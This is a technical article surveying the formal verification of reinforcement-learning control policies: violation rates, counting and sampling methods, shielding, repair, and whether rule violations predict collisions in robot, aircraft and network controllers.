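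Suppose the robot works in a narrow passage, where x_L is always below 0.2. Every such input satisfies x_L < 0.2 + x_R, so whenever the rule applies, the robot breaks it. Its violation rate is 16.7 per cent and its probability of failure is 100 per cent. Put the same robot in a wide hall where x_L is always above 0.3, and it never breaks the rule at all. The violation rate stays at 16.7 per cent in both buildings, because it takes no account of which inputs the robot meets. If p(x) describes how often each input *x* occurs while the precondition holds, and *V* is the violating part of the region, then:

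probability of a violation = ∫ p(x) dx over V

This equals the violation rate when p is uniform. For any other p, it can be anything from 0 to 1 if the policy breaks the rule on only part of the region.

A year earlier, in their 2020 paper, Corsi and the same two colleagues had correctly written that the rates don't measure the true probability of a violation and usually give "an upper or lower bound", because some inputs are more likely to appear than others.

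Counting all decisions, including those to which the rule doesn't apply, lowers the probability of failure but doesn't make the violation rate an upper bound on it. If the robot spends half its time next to a wall in the narrow passage, it breaks the rule in half of all its decisions, which is still three times the violation rate. If "failure" means at least one violation per run, the probability grows with the length of the run. A 1 per cent chance per decision becomes a 63 per cent chance over a hundred independent decisions.

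The bound may often hold in practice because training corrects mistakes mainly in the states the policy visits, so the remaining mistakes tend to lie in states it seldom reaches. This tendency weakens once the robot moves to a building unlike the ones it trained in. The policy also influences which states come up, because every decision changes what the robot observes next. A policy that drives close to walls will enter its violating region more often than one that keeps its distance, even if both have the same violation rate.

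If ProVe counts its undecided pieces as unsafe, the figure it reports is an upper bound in a narrower sense, because it can't be lower than the true share of the region's volume on which the policy fails.

ProVe returns the violating boxes, so an engineer can better estimate the probability of a violation by recording the robot's sensor readings during normal operation and calculating what fraction fall inside those boxes. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how representative the recordings are. Whether policies with lower violation rates have fewer collisions has to be tested separately.

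### The cost of an exact count

Computing the exact rate is harder than finding a single counterexample. Marzari and colleagues' counting method can use any ordinary verifier. For each box of inputs, it uses the verifier to check whether any input breaks the rule and whether any input obeys it. If no input breaks the rule, or none obeys it, the box needs no further splitting. Otherwise, the method halves the box and repeats both checks on each half. Each check is an NP-complete problem, and there may be thousands of them.

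They also proved that the counting problem is #P-complete. #P problems involve counting solutions, whereas NP problems involve only deciding whether one exists. The proof treats the inputs as discrete, at the finest resolution the computer can represent, and reuses the translation of 3-SAT into a neural network. Each assignment that satisfies the logical formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a fast method for counting violating inputs would also count satisfying assignments quickly, and no fast method for that is known. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, point out that unless P = NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even an approximate count within a constant factor of the true one.

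The exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. It hadn't finished after 24 hours for similar networks with five inputs or for the ACAS Xu networks.

The same work on counting therefore includes a randomised method, CountingProVe, which finds a lower limit for the rate. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the box at their median along one input so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After *s* such cuts, the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. Any given violating input has survived with probability 1/2ˢ, so multiplying by 2ˢ gives an estimate for the whole box that is right on average. The method then makes the estimate slightly smaller on purpose:

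estimate = 2^(s − β) × violating volume in the remaining piece / volume of the whole box

The average estimate is now 2^(−β) times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, a single estimate is too high with probability less than 2^(−β). CountingProVe repeats the procedure *t* times and uses the lowest result as its lower limit on the true rate. This limit is too high only if all *t* estimates are, so the probability of an error is below 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, that is 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 per cent. This error bound holds wherever the cuts are placed, though badly placed cuts make the limit looser. Running the method on the inputs that obey the rule gives an upper limit.

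For property 2 on one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent. It needed four hours.

### Sampling

If the rate is all the engineer needs, there is a much cheaper way, which is to draw random inputs from the precondition, run the network on each, and count the violations. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* needed this speed because its training method uses the violation rate as a penalty and has to recompute it again and again. Its authors compared sampling with ProVe on three rules for the TurtleBot3, averaging over ten policies:

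| Method | Mean violation rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| ProVe | 76.53% | 157 s |
| 100 samples | 76.00% | 0.053 s |
| 1,000 samples | 76.13% | 0.056 s |
| 10,000 samples | 76.17% | 0.060 s |

The relative error, as *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* reports it, is 0.69 per cent with 100 samples and 0.47 per cent with 10,000. The first figure makes 100 samples look better than they are. Averaging over ten policies and three rules lets individual errors cancel out. For a single policy with a true rate *v*, the standard error of an estimate from *n* samples is:

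√( v · (1 − v) / n )

At a rate of 76 per cent, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for 100 samples and 0.4 for 10,000. The larger sample takes only 7 milliseconds longer, so there is little reason to use the smaller one. The formula doesn't contain the number of inputs, which explains why sampling works so easily on networks for which an exact count is infeasible.

The sampled figures are also lower than ProVe's for every rule and sample size, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. ProVe might be counting some undecided pieces as unsafe, which would explain the gap, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

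What sampling can't deliver is a proof. If *n* random inputs all obey the rule, one can be confident to the level 1 − δ that at least a share *R* of the region is safe, where:

n = ln δ / ln R

For 99.9 per cent confidence that at least 99.5 per cent of the region is safe, this requires about 1,380 samples with no violations. More samples bring *R* closer to 1 but never all the way, and the robot may spend its time in the small part of the region that remains. Corsi and colleagues studied adversarial inputs and found that unsafe inputs can cluster in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to hit, and that even a few of them can have a large effect on safety.

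### Listing the regions

A rate doesn't show which regions the policy fails in. An engineer needs a list of those regions to retrain the policy on them or block it there. ProVe produces such a list, but it is slow to do so.

ε-ProVe, the method from the 2023 work on enumerating safe regions, keeps ProVe's cycle of cutting and settling but replaces interval propagation with sampling. In each box, it runs the network on 3,500 random inputs and looks at the difference between the scores. If the difference has the right sign for all of them, the box counts as safe. If it has the wrong sign for all of them, the box counts as unsafe, and otherwise ε-ProVe cuts it. (The 2020 paper had already tried sampled score ranges, and its safe rates on three ACAS properties came within 1 per cent of Neurify's.) The number of samples is higher than the 1,380 above because the guarantee has to hold for up to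 10,000 boxes at once. With 99.9 per cent confidence, no more than 0.5 per cent of any box on the safe list is unsafe. Boxes that are still mixed at the minimum size don't go on the list.

On one of the two-input networks, ε-ProVe found a safe rate of 78.5 per cent in 0.4 seconds, while the exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1 per cent. ε-ProVe is less useful for estimating the rate alone. For property 2 on one ACAS Xu network, it took 27 seconds and reported 97.5 per cent, while a million random samples took 0.6 seconds and gave 99.25 per cent. Unlike the sampling, ε-ProVe also gave the positions of 2,462 safe boxes.

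Thousands of small boxes are awkward to search and impossible to read. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, a method that aims for fewer, larger boxes. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network and trains a collection of shallow decision trees on them. Each branch of a tree ends in a box, and RF-ProVe collects the boxes whose training points all have the desired label. If a box contains too few points, RF-ProVe tests it with fresh samples and discards it if even one has the wrong label. Without this test, the error in two of the three control tasks was about 3.5 per cent instead of 0.3.

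The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues uses the results of that study to compare four methods. In two tasks, VCAS (an aircraft collision avoidance system with nine advisories) and Dubins rejoin (a flight-control task), the methods had to find the inputs for which the network chooses a particular action. Coverage is the share of those inputs that the listed boxes contain, and error is the share of the listed volume where the network doesn't choose that action. The box counts come from the original study.

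| Task (target coverage) | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (90%) | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole (75%) | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
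| Lunar Lander (75%) | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin (90%) | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

PREMAP computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs, so its boxes contain no errors. However, it is slow, and on Dubins rejoin it fell well short of its target. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems on the same task. RF-ProVe lists the fewest boxes, or ties for the fewest, on every task, although ε-ProVe is faster on CartPole and Lunar Lander.

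The methods stop once they reach the target coverage, so a coverage of 75 per cent isn't a failure here. If the boxes mark unsafe inputs, however, the list leaves out a quarter of them, and a robot that relied on it would treat those inputs as safe. Leaving out a quarter of the safe inputs would only make the robot more cautious than necessary. For use on a running robot, it is therefore better to list the safe regions and treat everything else as possibly unsafe.

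### Looking up regions while the robot runs

Corsi and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a robot could store its list of violating regions. Before each action, a simple controller would check whether the current input lies in one of them and, if so, prevent the violation. This is practical only if the list is short enough to search quickly. The Panda arm takes about 0.01 seconds to move one step of 2 degrees. At the low violation rates of the trained arm policies, searching the complete list always took less time than one step, so the arm could move without pausing. At a violation rate of about 12 per cent, the search took about 1.02 seconds, roughly a hundred times as long as the step.

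For a rule about a single decision, the controller hardly needs the list of regions. It can test directly whether the current readings satisfy the precondition and whether the rule forbids the action the network has just chosen, which takes a handful of comparisons at any violation rate. If the list is used, a better search would help. The regions come from repeated cuts, so a program could follow the cuts to the one piece that contains the current input, with one comparison per cut, instead of going through the whole list.

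A stored list of unsafe regions is also valid for only one network. Corsi, Amir and colleagues observed in their study of adversarial inputs that these regions move unpredictably during training, so the engineer has to recompute the list after any retraining.

### Verification-guided shielding

Stored regions are more useful when checking an action is slow. A shield is a separate program that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that would break a specification. The specification can be written in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic and can express rules such as "never collide" or "never repeat an action three times in a row". With a shield of 1,000 formulas, the Particle World policies ran 31 to 40 times slower than without one, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of their actions.

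In *Verification-Guided Shielding*, Corsi and colleagues switch the shield off wherever a verifier has proved that the policy doesn't need it. ε-ProVe first divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that are not. Marabou, a conventional verifier, then checks each probably safe region and moves it to the unsafe list if it finds a counterexample. In Particle World, this left about 60,000 unsafe regions per policy. Searching through so many would have used up much of the time saved, so the team merged neighbouring regions into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary. The team also tried compressing the list into a single logical formula, but looking up inputs that way was slightly slower, so they left this step out of the comparison.

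| | Shield always on | Shield on in unsafe regions only |
|---|---|---|
| Particle World: decisions checked | 100% | 29–45% |
| Particle World: running time compared with no shield | 31–40× | 13–22× |
| Mapless navigation: decisions checked | 100% | 1–62% |
| Mapless navigation: running time compared with no shield | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× |

The saving varies widely between policies trained in the same way. Two of the five navigation policies still needed the shield for more than half of their decisions, while the other three needed it for less than 4 per cent. Marabou's checks took about 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy in Particle World, but they run only once, before the robot is used.

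Those checks also make it safe to switch the shield off. For mapless navigation, the team skipped the checks to save time and relied on ε-ProVe alone, so a region without a shield may contain a small share of unsafe inputs. Specifying a shield takes more information than specifying a behavioural property, because the engineer has to know how the robot's actions change its surroundings.

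## Do policies that break their properties less often have fewer accidents?

The violation rate measures a share of possible inputs, so it can be far from a robot's real chance of making a mistake. It could still rank policies well if those with lower rates also crash less. The original evidence for this comes from the 2021 paper in which Corsi and colleagues introduced behavioural properties.

### Six aircraft policies with the same reward

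The team trained many collision avoidance policies for aircraft and measured how often each broke the two rules against turning towards a close intruder. From the policies with the maximum reward, they picked six with violation rates from about 50 per cent down to about 5 per cent. They then estimated a collision rate for each one:

| Policy | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|
| Violation rate about 50% | 14.21% |
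| About 40% | 9.34% |
| About 30% | 8.22% |
| About 20% | 5.04% |
| About 10% | 3.71% |
| About 5% | 0.72% |
| Policy that obeys all 15 standard ACAS Xu properties | 0.56% |

The violation rate and the accident rate fall together, with a correlation coefficient of 0.98. If they were unrelated, six policies would rank in the same order on both only once in 720 times. The best of the six also came close to the policy that obeys all 15 standard properties. Corsi and colleagues took this as a sign that two simple rules, written without deep knowledge of the task, can indicate safety about as well as a long list of detailed ones.

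However, the team only compared the policies' decisions with the correct actions given in a published dataset of dangerous situations. It didn't fly the encounters, even in simulation. A wrong advisory doesn't always cause a collision, because the next one may correct it. The comparison also measures something close to the violation rate. A policy that turns towards a nearby intruder breaks a rule and will usually disagree with the dataset too, so the violation and disagreement rates would be correlated whether or not the wrong turns led to crashes.

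Picking policies at even steps between 5 and 50 per cent also raises the correlation coefficient, because it gives a wide spread of violation rates. An engineer is more likely to be choosing between policies at 8 and 10 per cent, and the table is little help with that. With only one policy at each level, the table cannot show how much policies with the same violation rate differ in safety. It has no error margins either, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.56 per cent may be due to chance.

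### Compliance during training

The same paper tracked the success rate and safe rate of robot navigation and arm policies through training, repeating each task with different random seeds. The safe rate was high at first, when the policies hardly moved. It then rose with the success rate to its best values, but became unstable and fell late in training as the policies found shorter and riskier paths. By then, many versions of a policy had the same success rate but very different safe rates.

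The high compliance at the start shows that safe rates are only worth comparing between policies that do their task equally well. The late fall is harder to interpret because the paper gives no collision counts for these runs. A crash normally makes a navigation attempt fail, so if the success rate stayed level while compliance fell, the robots can't have been crashing much more often in their training rooms. In that case, the extra violations probably either happened in situations that those rooms seldom produced or were turns that did no harm.

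### Training in stages

*Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* reports both violations and collisions. The study trained a simulated Robotnik Kairos, a wheeled robot with 51 laser readings, in three ways. Each took six million steps:

- End-to-end training took place entirely in a difficult room with narrow corridors.
- Fine-tuning began in a room with only two obstacles, continued in one with a U-shaped wall, and finished in the difficult room.
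- Transfer used the same three rooms, but froze one more layer of the network at each move so that later training couldn't overwrite what the robot had already learned.

The team tested the policies in the difficult room and five new ones, and used ProVe to measure how often the policies broke five rules.

| Training | Mean violation rate | Collision rate compared with end-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 10.44% | – |
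| Fine-tuning | 9.42% | 0.8 points higher |
| Transfer | 6.86% | 10.1 points lower |

Transfer did best on both measures and almost halved the collision rate. Fine-tuning is a small exception to the pattern: it had fewer violations than end-to-end training but slightly more collisions, doing worse in four rooms and better in two. Fine-tuned policies also took more direct routes than the transfer policies. A robot that passes close to obstacles more often has more chances to make its remaining mistakes, even if its violation rate is fairly low.

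The comparison has only three data points, one per training method, and the methods differ in more than how well their policies follow the rules. Transfer may produce policies that navigate better, which would reduce both violations and collisions without one causing the other.

### Penalising violations during training

Researchers can test for a causal link by changing how well a policy obeys its rules. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* attempts this by subtracting a penalty Z from the reward:

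maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ) − Z ]

At each step, the algorithm checks whether the robot's current state meets any rule's precondition. If it does, the penalty is the policy's violation rate for that rule, estimated by sampling. If several rules apply, the penalty is the average of their violation rates.

The usual alternative is a fixed penalty for every collision, which requires the robot to crash many times before it learns what to avoid. The violation penalty also covers similar situations that the robot hasn't met. For example, a robot that goes straight on beside a wall still loses reward if it would have turned into the wall for 40 per cent of the sampled inputs.

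A policy can lower this penalty by making better decisions near obstacles or by staying far enough away from them that no rule applies. Staying away would prevent collisions even if the policy's decisions near obstacles were as bad as before, so a fall in collisions doesn't prove that the policy has learned to obey the rules.

The team compared four versions of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. One had no penalty, one had a penalty for collisions, one had the violation penalty, and one had an upper limit on collisions. They trained each version ten times and tested the best policy from each run in a new room, where the robot could drive through obstacles at a cost. The figures are averages with standard deviations:

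| Training method | Targets reached | Collision cost | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 63.7 ± 11.3 |
| Penalty for each collision | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 29.2 ± 9.5 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 18.8 ± 1.7 |
| Upper limit on collisions | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 19.5 ± 0.9 |

The violation penalty cut the collision cost by about two-thirds compared with training on reward alone, far more than the spread between runs. Its advantage over the collision penalty is less certain. The ranges of the two methods overlap on all three measures, mainly because results with the collision penalty varied so much, but with ten runs each, the difference in average collision cost is larger than chance would usually produce. Policies trained with an upper limit on collisions matched those trained with the violation penalty on collision cost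 and violations, within the spread between runs, but reached only a third as many targets. Their collision cost per target reached was the highest of any method, at 7.3 compared with 2.3 for the violation penalty.

The cost and violation columns agree closely, but this is partly a result of how the method works. The training algorithm counts violations only when the robot is in a state covered by a rule, and it adds a new rule after each unsafe event. If the test used the same calculation, a robot that kept away from obstacles would get a low violation score even if it would behave badly near one.

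ProVe's violation rates don't have this problem, because they cover the whole precondition wherever the robot goes. The team ran ProVe on the trained policies and added up the rates for the three main rules, so the worst possible total is 3:

| Training method | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Penalty for each collision | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| Violation penalty | 1.11 | 0.31 |
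| Upper limit on collisions | 1.21 | 0.37 |

With moving obstacles, all three safety methods greatly reduced the violation rate, although the differences between the methods were within the spread of the results. With fixed obstacles, the violation rates barely changed, but the policies trained without a penalty still had a higher collision cost than the others. The safety methods therefore reduced collisions without making the policies obey the rules in much more of the region. The policies may have done this by keeping away from obstacles, but the paper doesn't test that explanation and assumes that fewer violations mean fewer collisions.

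### Starting the robot near a violation

Another way to test the connection is to place a robot where its policy is likely to break a rule and see whether it crashes. Corsi and colleagues did this in a 2024 study of adversarial inputs, their term for inputs that make a policy behave unsafely. They call the violation rate the "adversarial rate".

The team first tested policies in a simple grid world, where an agent moves one cell at a time and detects obstacles in the four neighbouring cells. The rules forbid moving into an obstacle, so a policy that never breaks them can't collide. Each of the 25 policies went through 500 test runs, about 120,000 moves, without a collision. But ProVe found violations in all of them, and the policies did collide when the team sampled states near those violations.

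The team then tested nine policies for a TurtleBot4, five trained with PPO and four with another algorithm, TD3. The last two columns give the collision rate in ordinary tests and in tests that started near the policy's own violating inputs:

| Algorithm | Violation rate | Ordinary tests | Near violating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.8% | 1 ± 0.9% | 19 ± 2.4% |
| | 1.4% | 2 ± 1.1% | 23 ± 4.3% |
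| | 1.9% | 1 ± 0.7% | 17 ± 2.5% |
| | 2.1% | 1 ± 0.4% | 20 ± 3.5% |
| | 2.8% | 2 ± 1.3% | 21 ± 3.4% |
| TD3 | 1.0% | 1 ± 0.4% | 12 ± 1.3% |
| | 2.1% | 1 ± 0.3% | 19 ± 2.1% |
| | 4.5% | 1 ± 0.6% | 26 ± 2.2% |
| | 6.5% | 2 ± 1.5% | 34 ± 2.4% |

Robots that started near a violation were roughly 10 to 25 times as likely to collide. Those starting points might have been difficult for any robot, so the team also started four of the PPO policies near the fifth policy's violating inputs. Those four collided in 1 to 3 per cent of runs, about as often as in ordinary tests. The high collision rates therefore came from each policy's own bad decisions, which is good evidence that violations lead to crashes when a robot encounters them.

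The violation rate is much less useful for predicting collisions in ordinary tests. All nine policies collided in 1 or 2 per cent of runs, and the differences were within the margins of error. Even near violating inputs, collisions rose steadily with the violation rate only for the TD3 policies. The same study found that larger networks had higher violation rates. In navigation, the average rose from 1.69 per cent for the smallest networks to 4.59 per cent for the largest, although the team had selected policies with similar success and collision rates.

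Ordinary tests can miss these differences if they seldom include the dangerous situations. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reports that a verifier found 14,917 regions in which a network trained in simulated motorway driving broke its safety specification. In the simulator, the car in front very rarely braked, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond. A test in the same simulator would also have included few such cases, although real traffic includes many.

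### Repairing a policy after verification

Repair changes a policy that has failed verification so that it passes. Repair is closer to a controlled experiment than training a new policy is, because it can leave most of the original behaviour unchanged.

SpecRepair, the tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, repairs a network by training it further. It searches for counterexamples and adds a term for each one to the training loss:

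new loss = original loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −marginᵢ)

The margin is negative when the network breaks the rule, so the extra term is zero once the network follows the rule on that counterexample. If further training doesn't fix the violation, the tool doubles the weight μᵢ and trains again. A verifier then checks the whole network.

SpecRepair repaired 28 of 36 ACAS Xu cases. The repaired networks chose the same advisory as the originals for a median of 99.5 per cent of sampled inputs, so the repairs did little damage. But the study didn't measure accidents, and there is no reason to expect the repairs to prevent any, because all 28 were for property 2, whose violations engineers had judged acceptable.

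Further training can also create new violations. In the 2024 study of adversarial inputs, unsafe regions kept moving after the policies' performance levelled off, so correcting a policy in one region may cause mistakes in another.

A more recent method avoids this by changing only selected decisions. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes ReachECO, a tool applied to controllers that divide their inputs into small cells and have one action for each cell. ReachECO calculates which states the system can reach, finds those that lead to an unsafe state, and replaces only the actions responsible.

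One team tested a repair method on five controllers for a car following another at constant speed. Before repair, the controllers crashed in 12.2 to 33.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. After repair, none crashed, and the team proved that no crash was possible from any starting state it had verified. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because each crash had carried a 2,000-point penalty. The repairs changed the controllers' output in only 8.2 per cent of states on average, whereas retraining the same controllers until they passed verification changed 96.9 per cent of outputs.

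A second task was to dock a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that becomes stricter near the dock. One controller broke the limit in about 24 per cent of sampled runs from the region the team wanted to verify. ReachECO made it provably safe by correcting 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000.

These repairs show that correcting a policy's dangerous decisions can eliminate its accidents, but they don't show that enforcing rules such as "never turn right" would do the same. For the car, Kresse and colleagues knew exactly when full braking could still prevent a crash, and ReachECO used this boundary. A hand-written definition of "close" is much less precise, so obeying a rule that relies on it may prevent fewer crashes.

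### Testing whether the rules prevent accidents

If two policies perform their task equally well and the rules describe real dangers, a large difference in violation rate is a good reason to prefer the policy with fewer violations. A difference of one or two percentage points is too small to justify a preference, because the navigation policies' ordinary collision rates didn't reflect such differences. It is also unclear how much of the improvement from violation penalties comes from obeying the rules and how much from keeping away from obstacles.

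An experiment could separate these effects by enforcing the rules on a policy that is already trained. Before each action, a short program would check whether a rule forbids it and, if so, replace it with the highest-scoring permitted action. Researchers would run the policy with and without this program, using the same starting positions and obstacle movements, and count the crashes. Any reliable difference would come from enforcing the rules, since the network would be identical. As a control, the program could replace the same number of actions near obstacles at random, to check that the effect comes from the rules and not just from interrupting the policy.

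The violation penalty needs a different control, such as a group of policies trained with a penalty for being near an obstacle, regardless of what they would do there. If this group had as few collisions as the group trained with the violation penalty, keeping away from obstacles would be enough to explain the improvement.

Either experiment would need many runs, because good policies seldom crash. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the collision rate from 2 to 1 per cent, a team would need about 2,300 independent runs of each version. Some runs should take place in buildings unlike the training rooms, where the robot is more likely to encounter situations in which its policy breaks the rules.

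## How can a property cover a sequence of decisions?

Each rule so far applies to a single decision, and a robot can obey all of them without ever reaching its target. Amir and colleagues show a simulated TurtleBot that stays in one place, alternately turning right and left forever without hitting anything. A robot may have to turn one way to avoid an obstacle and the other way to face its target, so each turn could be sensible by itself, and the behaviour is irrational only because it repeats.

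A program that chooses how fast to send data over the internet can fail in the same way. Keeping the rate unchanged for one step on an idle network does no harm. But if the program never raises the rate, it leaves most of the network's capacity unused, and no single step shows the mistake.

### Safety and liveness

"Never turn right when an obstacle is close on the right" is a safety property, a rule that nothing bad ever happens. "The robot eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, a rule that something good eventually happens. Landers and Doryab give these informal definitions and report that researchers verifying policies trained by reinforcement learning typically try to prove properties of these two types.

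A finite record of a run can show that the system broke a safety property. It can't show that the system broke a liveness property if the required event might still happen after the record ends. That requires proof that the event will never happen, for example because the system is stuck in a cycle that doesn't include it.

| Rule | Type | What shows a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Never turn right when an obstacle is close on the right | Safety | One decision |
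| Go straight when the target is ahead and no obstacle is in view | Safety | One decision |
| Never collide | Safety | A run that ends in a collision |
| Eventually reach the target | Liveness | An endless run that never gets there |
| Eventually raise the sending rate if the network stays idle | Liveness | An endless run on an idle network without an increase |

The rule about going straight is a safety property, even though it is worded as a command, because one wrong decision breaks it. All the robot and aircraft rules in the 2021 proposal are safety properties of this kind. The bad event is an input together with the decision it produces, so a verifier can check each rule on one run of the network. To check whether a robot ever collides, the verifier also needs a description of the surroundings, because a collision depends on where the robot's earlier decisions have taken it.

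### Linking copies of the network

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, present a tool called whiRL that checks sequences of decisions with an ordinary verifier. It uses bounded model checking, which searches for violations within a fixed number of steps, *k*:

1. The tool makes *k* copies of the network and treats them as one large network. The first copy receives the first observation, x₁, the second receives x₂, and so on.
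2. The engineer states where a run may start, with a condition I(x₁).
3. The engineer links each copy to the next with a condition T(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁). It is true if the environment can produce the observation xᵢ₊₁ after the network's decision at xᵢ.
4. The engineer defines the bad states, B, or the good states, G.
5. The verifier searches for *k* observations that meet all the conditions at once.

For a safety property, the query asks for a run that contains a bad state:

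I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

For a liveness property, the last bracket gives way to two other conditions. No state in the run is good, and the final state repeats an earlier one:

¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁)

If the verifier finds such a run, the system can go round the cycle forever without reaching a good state.

The link T is the hardest part to write, because the environment can often react in several ways and there may be no exact model of it. Where an exact description is too complicated, Eliyahu and colleagues make T more permissive than the real environment. If the verifier then finds no bad run of the length it checked, none exists in reality. If it finds one, the run may include a step that could never happen, so the engineer has to check it.

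A search that finds no violation doesn't rule out violations in longer runs. It can also miss endless runs that never return to exactly the same state, which is always the case when one of the inputs is a counter. For these cases, Eliyahu and colleagues use "bounded liveness", which requires the system to reach a good state within a set number of steps.

### A two-step loop, worked through

Take a simplified robot that turns on the spot, 30 degrees at a time. It has three range readings, also 30 degrees apart, which are *a* on the left, *b* straight ahead and *c* on the right. Each lies between 0 and 1. The target's direction is θ, in degrees, with positive numbers to the left. The highest of these scores wins:

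left = a + θ/30

right = c − θ/30

forward = b

The policy prefers open space but is also strongly drawn towards the target. When the robot turns left, each object it sees moves one sensor to the right. The old left reading is now straight ahead, the old front reading is on the right, and a new reading *a′* appears on the left. The link between the two copies is therefore:

b′ = a, c′ = b, θ′ = θ − 30

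The verifier looks for an input at which the first copy turns left and the second turns right. Suppose that the target is straight ahead, so θ = 0. The first copy turns left if a > b and a > c, which means that the left has the most room. The second copy turns right if its score for "right", b + 1, is higher than both a′ − 1 and a. No reading exceeds 1, so this is true whenever *b* is above 0. One solution is:

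| Step | Left, ahead, right | Target | Scores for left, right, forward | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0° | 1, 0.6, 0.3 | Left |
| 2 | 0.8, 1, 0.3 | −30° | −0.2, 1.3, 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0° | 1, 0.6, 0.3 | Left |

Two copies are enough because the second turn undoes the first. If nothing in the room has moved, the robot gets the same readings at step 3 as at step 1 and makes the same decision. A check of "never turn right" with a limit of 0.05 would not flag step 2, where the obstacle on the right is at 0.3.

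A change in the surroundings can break the loop. In the simulation by Amir and colleagues, the robot avoided its loop and reached the target when there was one more obstacle 30 degrees to its left. After their robot turns, six of its seven range readings carry over, the distance to the target stays the same, and the target's direction changes by a known amount, so two copies of the network have 10 free inputs between them instead of 18. If a robot keeps turning the same way, the query must include twelve copies, because twelve turns of 30 degrees make a full circle.

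### Three controllers for computer networks

Eliyahu and colleagues tested whiRL on three systems whose policies were trained with reinforcement learning. They chose these systems because the neural networks are small and the inputs are quantities engineers understand, such as delays and download times.

Aurora decides whether an internet sender should raise, lower or keep its sending rate. For each of the last ten rate choices, it receives three statistics: whether delays are growing, how the delay compares with the shortest so far, and how many packets the sender sends for each one that arrives. The rules describe two situations. In the first, the network is idle. Delays are within 1 per cent of the shortest so far and every packet arrives, so there is probably spare capacity. In the second, delays are just as short but no more than half the packets arrive. The sender should then slow down,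 because this happens on links that can store few waiting packets and drop the rest.

Pensieve chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of a video. If pieces download faster than they play, there is no reason to stream the whole video at the lowest quality. If they download more slowly, high quality will make the video stall. DeepRM assigns computing jobs to a cluster of machines. Under its rules, it should start a job when there is room and wait when there is none.

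| System | Rule | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Don't keep the same rate forever on an idle network | Liveness | No violation up to k = 10 |
| | Eventually raise the rate on an idle network | Liveness | Violated at k = 2 |
| | Lower the rate when losses are heavy | Safety | Violated at k = 1 |
| | Eventually lower the rate if heavy losses continue | Liveness | No violation up to k = 8, then out of time |
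| Pensieve | Don't stay at the lowest quality when downloads are fast | Bounded liveness | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| | Don't stay above the lowest quality when downloads are slow | Bounded liveness | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |
| DeepRM | Start a job when half the capacity is free and five small jobs are waiting | Safety | Unclear |
| | Start a large job when all the capacity is free | Safety | Unclear |
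| | Wait when there is no capacity and five small jobs are waiting | Safety | Violated at k = 1 |
| | Wait when there is no capacity and five large jobs are waiting | Safety | Violated at k = 1 |

(One of the two unclear rules held and the other failed. The paper names the rule about small jobs as the one that held, but its explanation describes the rule about the large job.)

Aurora's two rules about heavy losses show why the choice between safety and liveness matters. The network sometimes keeps its rate steady for a step despite the losses, which breaks the safety rule. But whiRL found no cycle of up to eight steps in which the network never slows down. If a short delay is acceptable, the liveness rule better describes what the engineer wants, and breaking the stricter safety rule is not a serious fault.

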